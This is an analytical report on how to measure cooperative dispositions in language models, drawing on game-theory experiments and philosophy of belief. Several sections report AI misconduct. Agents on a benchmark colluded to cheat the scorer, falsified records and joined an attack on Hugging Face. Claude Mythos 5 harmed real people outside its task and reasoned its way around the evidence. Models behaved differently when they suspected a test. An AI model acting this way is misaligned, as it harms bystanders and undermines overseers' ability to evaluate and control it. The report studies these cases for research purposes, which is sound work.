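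Only the rows of this table bear directly on how cooperative a player is, so a high rate of broken announcements isn't a measure of selfishness. More than half of the broken announcements in the one-shot games didn't harm the group. A model that announced it would catch two fish and did so while the lake collapsed would get a better honesty score than one that broke the same announcement to save the lake.

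The bottom right cell is still worse than plain defection. When a model announces that it will order the expensive meal, the other diners can protect themselves, but a false promise to order the cheap one may persuade them to give up points for the model's benefit. Someone choosing a model to negotiate with other agents should care about this difference even if both models are equally selfish.

A player who keeps a promise to cooperate may care about the partner, about keeping its word, or both. In Vanberg's experiment, about half of the students cooperated with a partner to whom they had promised nothing. The rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher when they had made the partner a promise themselves.

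Researchers could make the same separation with models by running one social dilemma with no announcement, with one the model wrote itself, and with one another model had made to the same partner. The prompts would have to omit the instruction to maximize points. Cooperation without an announcement would show how much the model gives up for others when it has no promise to keep. The difference between cooperation after its own promise and after another model's would show how much it cooperates because it made the promise itself.

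## Play with higher stakes or real consequences

When a diner breaks a promise in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the others lose only points, which have no value outside the game. Models might keep their promises more often or less often if the stakes were higher. The easiest way to test this is to write larger numbers in the prompt. Other researchers let a shared resource run out. In two incidents in July 2026, agents acted on real people and companies.

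### Multiplying the payoffs

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in English or Vietnamese. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for partner | 10 for you, 0 for partner |
| **You defect** | 0 for you, 10 for partner | 6 for you, 6 for partner |

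The researchers then multiplied every penalty by 0.1 or by 10. A fully rational player would not react to this. Defecting saves a selfish player 2 or 4 points at the original scale and 20 or 40 at the larger one, so in a single round it is the better move at either scale. An altruist has no reason to change either. If the partner cooperates, cooperating adds 2 points to a player's own penalty and spares the partner 8, so a player who puts weight a on the partner's penalty should cooperate if 8a > 2(1 − a), which means a > 0.2. Multiplying both sides by 10 doesn't change that threshold.

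The scale of the penalties can matter to a player with a motive that doesn't grow with them, such as a dislike of breaking a norm. It can also matter to a player who makes errors. In Abels and colleagues' formula, larger payoffs have the same effect as higher precision, so choices should move away from 50-50 toward the option the player already preferred.

GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. However, total penalties in the same study suggest that all three models defected more when the penalties were smallest, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's round-by-round choices. Language also affected the results, with GPT-4o and Mistral strongly favoring defection in Vietnamese even when both players had instructions to be cooperative.

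The same group's larger follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), is better evidence. It tested five newer models at ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, in five languages. Each player's prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." The last two columns give the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points.

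| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Random error can't easily account for this, because it would not move a player from one side of 50% to the other. The largest changes came at the small end of the range. Raising the penalties from their ordinary size to a thousand times that had no consistent effect, so these results give no reason to expect models in general to become more or less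 cooperative as penalties grow.

The negative persona effects are stranger because they mean that "selfish" players cooperated more than "cooperative" ones. Han, Huynh and colleagues say their data don't establish why. The models may sometimes have treated penalties as points to collect. The table would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. The move that the researchers count as cooperation would earn more whatever the partner does (2 instead of 0, or 10 instead of 6), and the move they count as defection would be the generous one. A model could then follow its persona and have its moves counted as the opposite.

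Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have made this mistake in Vietnamese at the earlier study's smallest scale. The Chinese and Arabic prompts in both projects' software encourage it, because they list penalties but ask the player to maximize a reward. The 2025 paper itself lists the 10-point penalty as the "temptation" payoff. It is unclear why small decimals would make the misreading more common.

Changing how much a player loses by cooperating, relative to what the others gain, had a more predictable effect. Huynh and colleagues also ran a three-player public goods game in which each player could contribute 10 points, and the total was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split equally. At 1.1, a contributor loses 6.33 points and each other player gains 3.67. At 2.9, the contributor loses 0.33 and each other player gains 9.67. Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models in both languages,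 as one would expect of imperfect players who care at least a little about their own points or their partners'.

Neither study collected the models' predictions of how cooperative they would be, so they can't show whether the gap between what models say and how they play grows with the stakes. They do show that a gap measured with one set of numbers may differ when the same game uses different units.

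### Shared resources that can run out

In a simulation of a shared resource, a greedy choice can end the game for everyone. The best-known example is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river for up to 12 rounds. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the resource starts with at most 100 units, each agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units remain, the resource collapses.

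If five agents take 10 units each, the remaining 50 double to 100, and they can repeat this for all 12 rounds and collect 600 units. If they take 12 each, only 2 more, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third round with a total of 160 units.

Only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study kept the resource going. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the others failed because they could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. Their overfishing was therefore mainly a failure of competence, like moves that hurt both players in repeated games. GovSim can also give an agent a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as it did, which supplies some of the missing reasoning. *Theory of Scene* removes both this hint and the discussion between rounds, so the agents have only the stock and earlier harvests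 from which to work out that they should hold back.

The discussions in GovSim contain many statements about conservation, but the usual scores don't measure them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the five standard measures: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse. All five are calculated from what agents take, so two groups with the same catches would get the same scores even if only one had promised restraint.

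Some successors make it easier to compare what models say with how they play. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), candidates publish agendas and the group elects one of them. Every agent still harvests in private, and only the leader sees how much each one really took. The remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, so a group could keep to a sensible agenda and still lose the resource through bad luck. To tell whether the group kept to the agenda, a researcher would therefore have to look at the catches rather than at whether the group survived.

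*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports another difference between what agents propose and what they do. Five agents fish, discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. In one setting the lake can barely support all five, and in another fishing alone can't support them. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group, but they almost never passed the ones that removed a member. They did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, and they voiced ethical concern throughout.

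An agent that votes against removing a member may be protecting that member, even if the group then starves, so those votes should not be counted as selfishness. They show that a well-designed proposal is poor evidence of what a group will accept, but not whether the agents cared too little about the group or too much about the individual.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The most discussed case of apparent sacrifice comes from a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the benchmark. The agents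 began working together to find a way to cheat the scoring program, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information. Judged only by the outcome, this looks like the self-sacrificing cooperation that dictator games try to measure.

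How much these agents gave up is less clear. Agents that recruited others looked for those with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter argued that its target had lost any chance of a score, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. An agent that believes its task is hopeless gives up little by abandoning it, just as a player gives up little by donating points that are about to expire. A working cheat might also have helped the agent that took the risk, if its run survived.

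The agents also cooperated with one another against people outside the group. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers." A single cooperation score would not show whom they were willing to help or harm.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), Perrault and Wilder argue that the sacrifices alone can't show that agents valued the others' success for its own sake. The agents may have helped similar agents because they had the same goals, in which case they should stop when those goals conflict, while agents that care about their group should keep helping. The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, in an analysis reported by i24NEWS in November (*AI agents are learning to work together*, 2026), suggests that agents may have given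 in to pressure, imitated human stories of solidarity, or learned from training that rewarded a group's success. If pressure was the cause, sacrifices should depend more on how insistent a recruiter was than on how much the group stood to gain.

To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder built a simulation in which models do tasks to earn credits. In one example, a model has 9 credits, another has 20, and each must pay 10 at the end of the round or be shut down. The first model chooses the tasks for both, and the second never learns of this, so it can't return a favor. They conclude that different models cooperate for quite different reasons, but that small changes in the task description can greatly change what a model does.

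One incident can show that a behavior occurs outside a designed game, and it can refute a claim that a model never acts that way. We can't estimate a rate from it without knowing how many agents had the same opportunity and declined it. The 700 participants also read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. And people heard about this incident because it was extraordinary, so it's a poor guide to how often agents make small sacrifices in ordinary work.

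### Calling an act harmful and doing it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned one of its own incidents into an experiment. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful, unauthorized steps against real people uninvolved in the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

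During the most serious run, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, and it did not call its act harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked whether better information would have stopped it. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the main target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no real consequences or asked it about the situation.

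With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued in every observed run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often carried out acts that, when asked, they called harmful.

The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The questions also asked models to judge the act rather than predict their own behavior. A driver can sincerely say that speeding is dangerous and still speed, without having made a wrong prediction. The test measured willingness to harm a stranger to finish a task, which is related to cooperation but differs from sharing or contributing to a common good.

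In many runs, the model may not have made this judgment at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This resembles Shi and colleagues' finding that models often break announcements without mentioning them. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave bad arguments for believing that its target was simulated, and none of the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported the target being real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

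### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may change what it says, what it does, or both. Suppose a model would normally say it will give 70 points and then give 40, a gap of 30. If suspicion raises only the claim, to 80, the gap grows to 40. If it raises only the gift, to 60, the gap shrinks to 10. If it raises both, the gap is 20, and the model looks more generous than it normally is on both measures.

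A model may play to win if it thinks researchers are testing its skill, but give more away if it thinks they are testing its character.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness that its conduct is being tested from a belief that its surroundings are simulated. Awareness of a test can make a model look better than it is, while believing the surroundings are simulated can make it look worse, because no real person would be harmed. The researchers examined both in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage of misconduct in 60% of runs and considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2%. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, reached that stage in 0.3% of runs, but newer Anthropic models also suspected such a test much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the stage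 in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

These figures include only suspicions that appear in the model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to express less awareness of being evaluated, which made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The experiment is better evidence that awareness affects behavior than a correlation between the two would be.

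The problem remains even when the consequences are real, because a model may not believe they are. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of an exercise. The agents at OpenAI expected a program to read the record of their actions, and many looked for ways to falsify the record. Both incidents began as evaluations, so they don't show how the same models would treat others in everyday work.

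## Whether statements or game play should count as the disposition

Once Claude Mythos 5 had enough evidence that its target was a real person, it usually judged that continuing would be harmful, but it continued anyway. With more runs, we could measure both tendencies more precisely, but we still couldn't settle whether the model is averse to harming strangers, because that depends on what we mean when we say a model has a disposition. The same question comes up when a model endorses sharing and then keeps its points.

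Many economists count only choices. Some philosophers give priority to sincere statements, and one school of psychology treats statements and acts as expressions of a single disposition. A model may also have several dispositions, or none. Most of these ideas were about people, and some fit models badly.

### Counting choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. If a shopper buys pears when apples would have cost no more, the shopper reveals a preference for pears. The theory requires only that choices be consistent, so a shopper who picks pears over apples today should not pick apples over the same pears tomorrow. It makes no claims about pleasure or any other mental state. Some economists even treat choosing and maximizing utility as the same thing, a view the philosopher Hausman (2012) criticizes.

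The argument for applying this to cooperation has three premises:

1. Whoever chooses between sharing and keeping has to give something up.
2. A statement requires no such sacrifice, so anyone can make it, whatever they prefer.
3. Choices predict later choices.

If all three are true, a model that keeps its points is disposed to keep them, whatever it says about sharing.

The best-known objection comes from the economist Amartya Sen. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen 1973) considers two players in a prisoner's dilemma who would each rather defect but who both follow a moral rule of acting as if they preferred to cooperate. Both cooperate and end up better off by their real preferences. Someone who inferred those preferences from their moves would be wrong.

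It is just as easy to see a model keep its points and wrongly conclude that it doesn't prefer mutual giving. In the version of the game described at the start of this report, suppose a model values 200 points each at 4, getting 300 while its partner gets nothing at 3, 100 each at 2, and getting nothing while its partner gets 300 at 1. If the partner gives with probability p, giving is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and keeping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so giving is better only if p is above 1/2. A model that puts the probability at 40% will therefore keep its points, even though mutual giving is its favorite outcome.

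*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) examines in detail a reply from the game theorist Ken Binmore. Binmore wants the payoffs to include everything that motivates a player, including moral rules. A player who cooperates out of principle then gets extra value from cooperating, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma for that player. To find the true payoffs, we ask what the player would do if they already knew the other player's move. Someone who would defect whichever move the other player made will also defect without knowing the move.

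Lehtinen agrees that a player with those payoffs should defect, but denies that moves in the game can define the payoffs. The four outcomes make six pairs, and a player who knows the other's move compares only two of them. If the other cooperates, the player chooses between 200 each and getting 300 while the other gets 0. If the other defects, the player chooses between 100 each and getting 0 while the other gets 300. No move shows whether the player prefers 200 each to 100 each, although the game is a dilemma only because both players do. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, similarly argues that each player in the game prefers the outcomes where the other cooperates, but can't express that preference through their own move.

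A researcher could offer a language model all six pairs as separate choices outside the game. Abels and colleagues used preference tests of roughly this kind. Their uninstructed models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but hardly any in the games. Both results came from choices, so we can't use the rule "count the choices" to decide which to believe.

Binmore's reply also makes the theory less useful for identifying cooperation. If the payoffs include every motive, we can no longer tell from a gift whether the giver cares about the partner or about keeping a rule. This matters only when the two motives conflict, as when a player in Shi and colleagues' fishing game can save the lake only by going back on what it announced.

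The third premise needs qualifying too. Models' choices in one of Abels and colleagues' games did help predict their choices in another. But Blandfort and Pawar also tried to forecast behavior by watching models in new scenarios written from a description of each evaluation. These forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the evaluations. Giving the scenario writer the exact test items didn't help (0.11). The correlation was much higher, 0.56, for the scenarios about blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. So a model's choice in one situation may not predict its choice in another that looks similar.

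A model's choices may still be the best evidence of its disposition in many cases. The objections count against the stronger claim that the disposition is nothing more than those choices.

### Counting statements

The philosophical view closest to trusting statements is *intellectualism*. Marley-Payne defines it in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* as the view that when people's words and behavior conflict, they believe what they say. Its main appeal is the idea that beliefs are intelligent states that only language and conscious judgment are sophisticated enough to express.

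For cooperation, the argument starts from the premise that a cooperative disposition includes the aim of benefiting others. A move expresses that aim only if the player understands the payoffs and has an option that would serve it. Andric's all-or-nothing scenarios sometimes offered no such option. A statement doesn't depend on either condition, so if a model says it favors sharing but plays selfishly in a crude or confusing game, the statement may be the better guide to its aim.

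*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) gives a good example of misleading behavior. Ben reads that a bridge on his route to work has closed, and he understands that he must go another way. The next morning he drives toward the bridge out of habit. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, two philosophers whom Schwitzgebel discusses, would say that Ben believes the bridge is closed and that his driving reflects something other than belief. A reminder is enough to correct Ben, without any argument.

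A model that grabs points because games are usually about winning might be like Ben. Researchers could check by reminding it, in neutral terms, what each move does to the other player. (Reminding it of its stated aim would be closer to an instruction.) If its play changes at once, the earlier moves were poor evidence of its aim. If it clearly understands the consequences and still plays the same way, researchers can no longer excuse its moves as a habit from other games.

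A model can say it values cooperation without giving anything up and without having any such aim, which is the obvious objection to counting its statements as its disposition. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' self-descriptions are largely generic, so the statement may not even be about the model making it. Schwitzgebel further objects that intellectualism is too comfortable, because people who have reached the right opinion about equality or respect can regard the matter as closed and never examine how they treat anyone. A company that has trained its model to give good answers on an altruism questionnaire could similarly fail to examine how the model behaves.

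Defenders can reply that a sincere statement is partly a commitment. Several philosophers whom Schwitzgebel cites hold that someone who professes a belief takes on the task of living up to it. A generic statement can commit the speaker as well as an original one, just as standard wedding vows bind the people who say them.

But the reply works only if the commitment lasts. A person can remember a resolution the next day, but a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others unless its developer gives it one. For most of the models Kocielnik and colleagues tested, answers stopped predicting behavior once the two were in separate conversations. A model's statement that it is generous may therefore influence its behavior while the statement is still in the conversation, but a questionnaire score from last month does not.

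### One disposition at different costs

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that words and deeds don't need to compete. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Saying that you favor something and acting on it are both behaviors that express the same disposition.
2. These behaviors differ in how much they cost.
3. The stronger the disposition, the higher the cost a person will accept.

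Most people will therefore do the easy things, and fewer will do the hard ones. At LaPiere's hotels, refusing Chinese guests by letter was easier than turning away the two travelers at the desk. Owners who refused by letter but accepted the travelers in person may have been moderately prejudiced. They would have been inconsistent if they had turned the travelers away in person and then written that Chinese guests were welcome.

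In *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010) take up this idea and conclude that gaps between attitude and behavior are an illusion. Campbell had expected anyone who does a hard thing to do every easier one as well. That is too strict, since even a committed environmentalist sometimes forgets to recycle. Kaiser and colleagues therefore use the *Rasch model*, which gives only a probability for each behavior:

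P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − d)))

Here t is the strength of the disposition and d is the difficulty of the behavior. When the two are equal, P is 50%. If a language model has t = 1 and endorsing cooperation has a difficulty of −2, then t − d is 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and P is 1/1.05, or 95%. The table shows the same calculation for harder behaviors and for two other models.

| Strength of disposition | Endorses cooperation (d = −2) | Shares at low cost (d = 0) | Shares at high cost (d = 2) |
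|---|---|---|---|
| t = −1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| t = 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| t = 3 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

The model in the middle row endorses cooperation almost every time and makes the costly gift about a quarter of the time. One unchanging disposition produced both figures, although the difference looks like hypocrisy.

The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how cooperative a model is. The models with t = −1 and t = 1 both have a gap of 68 percentage points between endorsement and costly sharing, though one is far more generous than the other. The most generous model has a gap of 26 points. A model with t = −5 would have a gap of only about 5 points, because it would hardly ever endorse cooperation.

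The table also shows why easy questions are a poor way to distinguish between cooperative models. In 20 trials, the models with t = 1 and t = 3 would endorse cooperation about 19 and 20 times, respectively, a difference that chance could easily hide. They would make the costly gift about 5 and 15 times.

#### Can the view be wrong?

Inferring a disposition from someone's behavior and then using it to explain the same behavior explains nothing. Campbell worried about this circularity. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, reply that researchers can estimate the disposition from one set of behaviors and use it to predict others. They also require researchers to work out in advance which behaviors should be harder. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a broken promise by saying that it must have been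 very hard to keep.

They illustrate the method with the 1984 US presidential election. From 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, they estimated how strongly each of 2,257 people favored Reagan over Mondale. This single number raised the chance of correctly identifying how someone later reported voting from 58% to 87%. However, a version with separate attitudes toward the two candidates fit the opinions much better, and the two attitudes had a correlation of only −0.44. So a single scale can fit fairly well and predict well even when people really have two attitudes. (Voting for the candidate you prefer is also an unusually easy act to predict, so the 87% shouldn't raise hopes for costly generosity.)

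Campbell's view predicts that the behaviors will have the same order of difficulty for every language model, and that the models will rank in the same order on every measure. The Rasch model also requires that going from t = −1 to t = 1 multiply the odds of every behavior in the table by the same amount, about 7.4.

Some existing results don't fit a single ranking of games by how hard it is to cooperate in them. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Qwen3 4B contributed everything to the public good but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3 32B did nearly the opposite. A defender of a single ranking could plausibly say that such small models misunderstood the games, but that claim would need evidence.

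A fuller test could use Andric's 24 models and 32 items (15 statements and 17 scenarios). Researchers could fit one disposition to all the items, then fit separate dispositions for statements and choices, and check whether the separate dispositions predict held-out answers better. An almost perfect correlation between the two estimated dispositions would support Campbell's view. Andric's overall scores had a correlation of only 0.36, though noise may have lowered it. A conclusive test would probably need more than 24 models.

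#### What a cost is to a model

For people, the costs in Campbell's view are money, time, effort and disapproval. It is unclear whether a language model bears any of these. Researchers can still call a behavior difficult if few models do it, and the formula will still work. Kaiser and colleagues might accept this, because they regard the link between a disposition and its expressions as formal rather than causal. But difficulty then cannot explain why few models share at high cost, because "difficult" means only that few models do it.

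The formula also requires the difficulty to be about the same for everyone. But in Ye and colleagues' experiment, switching from prose to a bulleted list greatly reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation and hardly changed DeepSeek V3.2's. The formula would allow for this if DeepSeek was already cooperating almost always or almost never, because percentages barely move near 0 and 100. Otherwise, the layout changed the difficulty for only one of the models.

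### Several dispositions, or none

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised by an insightful comment from a Black student than from a white one, and this bias affects her grading. The example raises the question of whether she believes what she argues.

Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies, including what one says, infers, feels and does. Someone can have some of these tendencies and lack others, and no sharp line separates having enough of them from having too few. The most accurate answer describes where she acts like an egalitarian and where she doesn't.

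We already talk this way about ordinary things. Schwitzgebel's computer is reliable except just after a print job, so it is reliable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, "she believes in equality" is a fair answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a bad one for a Black student deciding whether to take her class.

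The philosopher Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, defends a different account, in which a person's confidence changes with the situation. A Stoic may be sure that death is not bad while sitting at a desk, and much less sure when facing death. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to say what Juliet thinks about race while she is mowing the lawn. The same problem would arise for a model between conversations, when it is producing nothing. We could still say what it would do if given a certain prompt, but then we are back to listing tendencies and conditions.

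People who ask whether a model is cooperative usually want an answer they can apply to a new case. A short list of how the model behaves under different conditions can give them one. For example, a useful description of GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's public goods game needs only two entries: it nearly always contributed when it answered directly, and usually didn't when it reasoned first. If a model needs a separate entry for every layout and every order of the options, it would be more accurate to say that it has no cooperative disposition in that game.

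#### Models as players of roles

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a more radical reason for doubting that a model has such a disposition. A language model continues text to fit what came before. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would say. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on their account the system that produces it has none.

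Shanahan and colleagues compare how a language model plays a character to how it plays twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it. A language model may pick nothing and just give answers that are consistent with one another. If the other player gives up and asks for the object, the model names something that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, they argue, a model doesn't commit to one character at the start. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows them down.

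If language models play characters, a questionnaire and a game may bring out different ones. The questionnaire elicits a thoughtful assistant describing its values, and the game may elicit a player who wants to win. Neither character would then express the model's real attitude, just as neither Romeo nor Macbeth expresses the attitude of an actor who plays both.

But their argument is mainly about base models, and alignment training is designed to make one character appear far more reliably than the rest. Affonso found that several large Claude models cooperated at nearly the same rate across a wide set of games, so at least some default characters are quite stable. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that once a model can send email or otherwise affect the world, it matters less whether it acts for itself or only plays a character that does. The difference would have mattered little to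 the people Mythos 5 targeted.

Their account is therefore more convincing as a claim about what has the disposition than as a reason to deny that there is one. It also risks explaining too much, because any gap between words and play can be explained by assuming two characters. To support the account, researchers would need separate evidence that the character changed. They could check, for instance, whether the generous direction that Zhang and colleagues found inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active during the questionnaire and inactive during the game.

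### Weights, prompts and characters

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they are a natural candidate for what has the disposition. But the same weights can produce very different behavior under different prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama gave away an average of 49.1% when prompted to be a generous decision maker and 22.1% when prompted to be a selfish one. Its overall average would be 35.6% if half of its prompts were generous and half selfish, and 24.8% if nine in ten were selfish. A single figure for the weights is therefore meaningful only for a specified mix of prompts.

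Ascribing the disposition to the model together with its prompt solves this problem and matches what experiments measure. It also suits the many companies that run a model under a fixed set of instructions. But every change of prompt could then create a new agent with its own disposition, which would be silly when the change is only from a paragraph to a bulleted list with the same content. A sensible compromise is to treat the instructions about role and goals as part of what has the disposition, and to test that disposition across different layouts and wordings.

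The character may be the best candidate for comparing versions of a product. Users expect the assistant called Claude to have the same values after an update, even though the weights are new. But a character has no fixed boundary. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, the conversation adds to the description of the character and can overwrite it. An assistant that starts a ten-round game as a cooperator may be playing a bitter rival by round eight, with the same weights and instructions.

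Under this report's definition, it is usually best to attribute a cooperative disposition to the model together with its instructions, because a stable tendency needs conditions that someone can state and repeat, and a prompt can be written down exactly.

### Four hard cases

#### A model that cooperates only when watched

Suppose a model shares when it suspects a test and keeps everything when it doesn't. If we treat its choices as its disposition, we need to observe them in both situations. Together, they suggest that it cares about how it looks rather than about its partner. Its statements don't help us see this, because it would presumably also claim to favor sharing when it suspects a test.

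Campbell's view could treat an audience as making sharing easier. For a model with t = 1, lowering the difficulty from 2 to −1 would raise sharing from 27% to 88%. But the audience would have to lower the difficulty by the same amount for every model. The formula fails if two models share equally often in private, but with an audience one changes a lot and the other doesn't change at all.

Schwitzgebel would say that the model is cooperative when watched and not otherwise. That is accurate, but in this case it also seems fair to say that the model is not cooperative. Sharing benefits the partner just as much when nobody is watching, so a model that stops sharing then was not responding to that benefit.

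#### A model that misreads the payoffs

Some of the models that Han, Huynh and colleagues tested may have treated penalties as points to collect. Anyone who relied on the recorded choices would then mistake selfish models for cooperative ones, and vice versa.

This case supports statements most strongly, because a researcher can ask the model what each move does to each player and discover the error. A researcher who followed Campbell's view would notice that something was wrong, because the models that were most generous on other measures would be the least "cooperative" on this one, but wouldn't identify the cause. Calling the model "in between" would be a mistake, since it may have a definite aim and a wrong idea of how to achieve it. Once the researcher corrects the misunderstanding, the model's next moves will show whether it has such an aim.

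#### A model told to maximize points

The defections that Tewolde and colleagues recorded under this instruction reveal very little about what the models would have done without it.

In Campbell's terms, the instruction makes cooperating so hard that differences between models become hard to detect. At a difficulty of 6, a model with t = 1 would cooperate in about 0.7% of games, and a much more generous model, with t = 3, in about 5%. In 20 games, the most likely result for both is no cooperation.

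A statement the model made without the instruction might be better evidence of its default behavior. But anyone who has to deal with the instructed model should treat it as uncooperative, as its defections show, even though the same weights would share under another prompt.

#### A disposition masked by instructions

Philosophers say a disposition is *masked* when something prevents it from showing. A glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, but it is still fragile. Suppose a company tells two AI assistants never to give away computing time, and neither does. Without the instruction, one would share spare computing time with a colleague's assistant and the other would not. They act the same at work, so counting only what they do there would miss the difference in their dispositions.

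Masks can also hide bad tendencies. An explicit prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's simulated attacks, but that is no reason to think the model would hold back in a situation its instructions didn't cover.

The comparison with glass is imperfect because a glass can be removed from its packing, while a model without instructions still has to respond to some text, even if that text is only a question. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that users who trick a chatbot into making threats show that the model can play a nasty character, but don't uncover a true self behind the polite one. So anyone who claims that instructions mask a model's cooperative disposition has to specify the prompt under which that disposition would show.

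Such excuses must also have a limit, because if we excused every failure, we could ascribe any disposition to anyone. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalization useless. In his example, a man believes the ice is thin but doesn't warn other skaters because he hasn't seen them, and his silence is no reason to doubt his belief. Under this rule, we can also excuse a model for not sharing when one instruction forbids it. But if a model shares only when it has no goal, no time to reason and no points at stake, excusing its other failures would make "cooperative" useless for predicting what it will do in most of the settings where people use it.

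### Prediction, blame and choosing a delegate

In *Two Roles for Belief Attribution* (2017), Schwitzgebel distinguishes between saying what someone believes to indicate what they would endorse and saying it to indicate how they will act. Endorsement and action usually go together, but when they don't, we have to give up part of what we normally mean by "believes." His essay *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues for keeping the connection with action because that is what we ought to care about most. For language models, whether statements or game play should count as the disposition depends more on who is asking.

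For *prediction*, choices should count most if they come from situations very similar to the one being predicted, with the same instructions. Statements are worth adding if they improve the forecast, which researchers can check. If Campbell's view turned out to fit models, it would be the most efficient option, because researchers could use a few quick questions and easy games to predict demanding behavior that is hard to test. The results for the two Qwen models are a reason not to assume that it fits.

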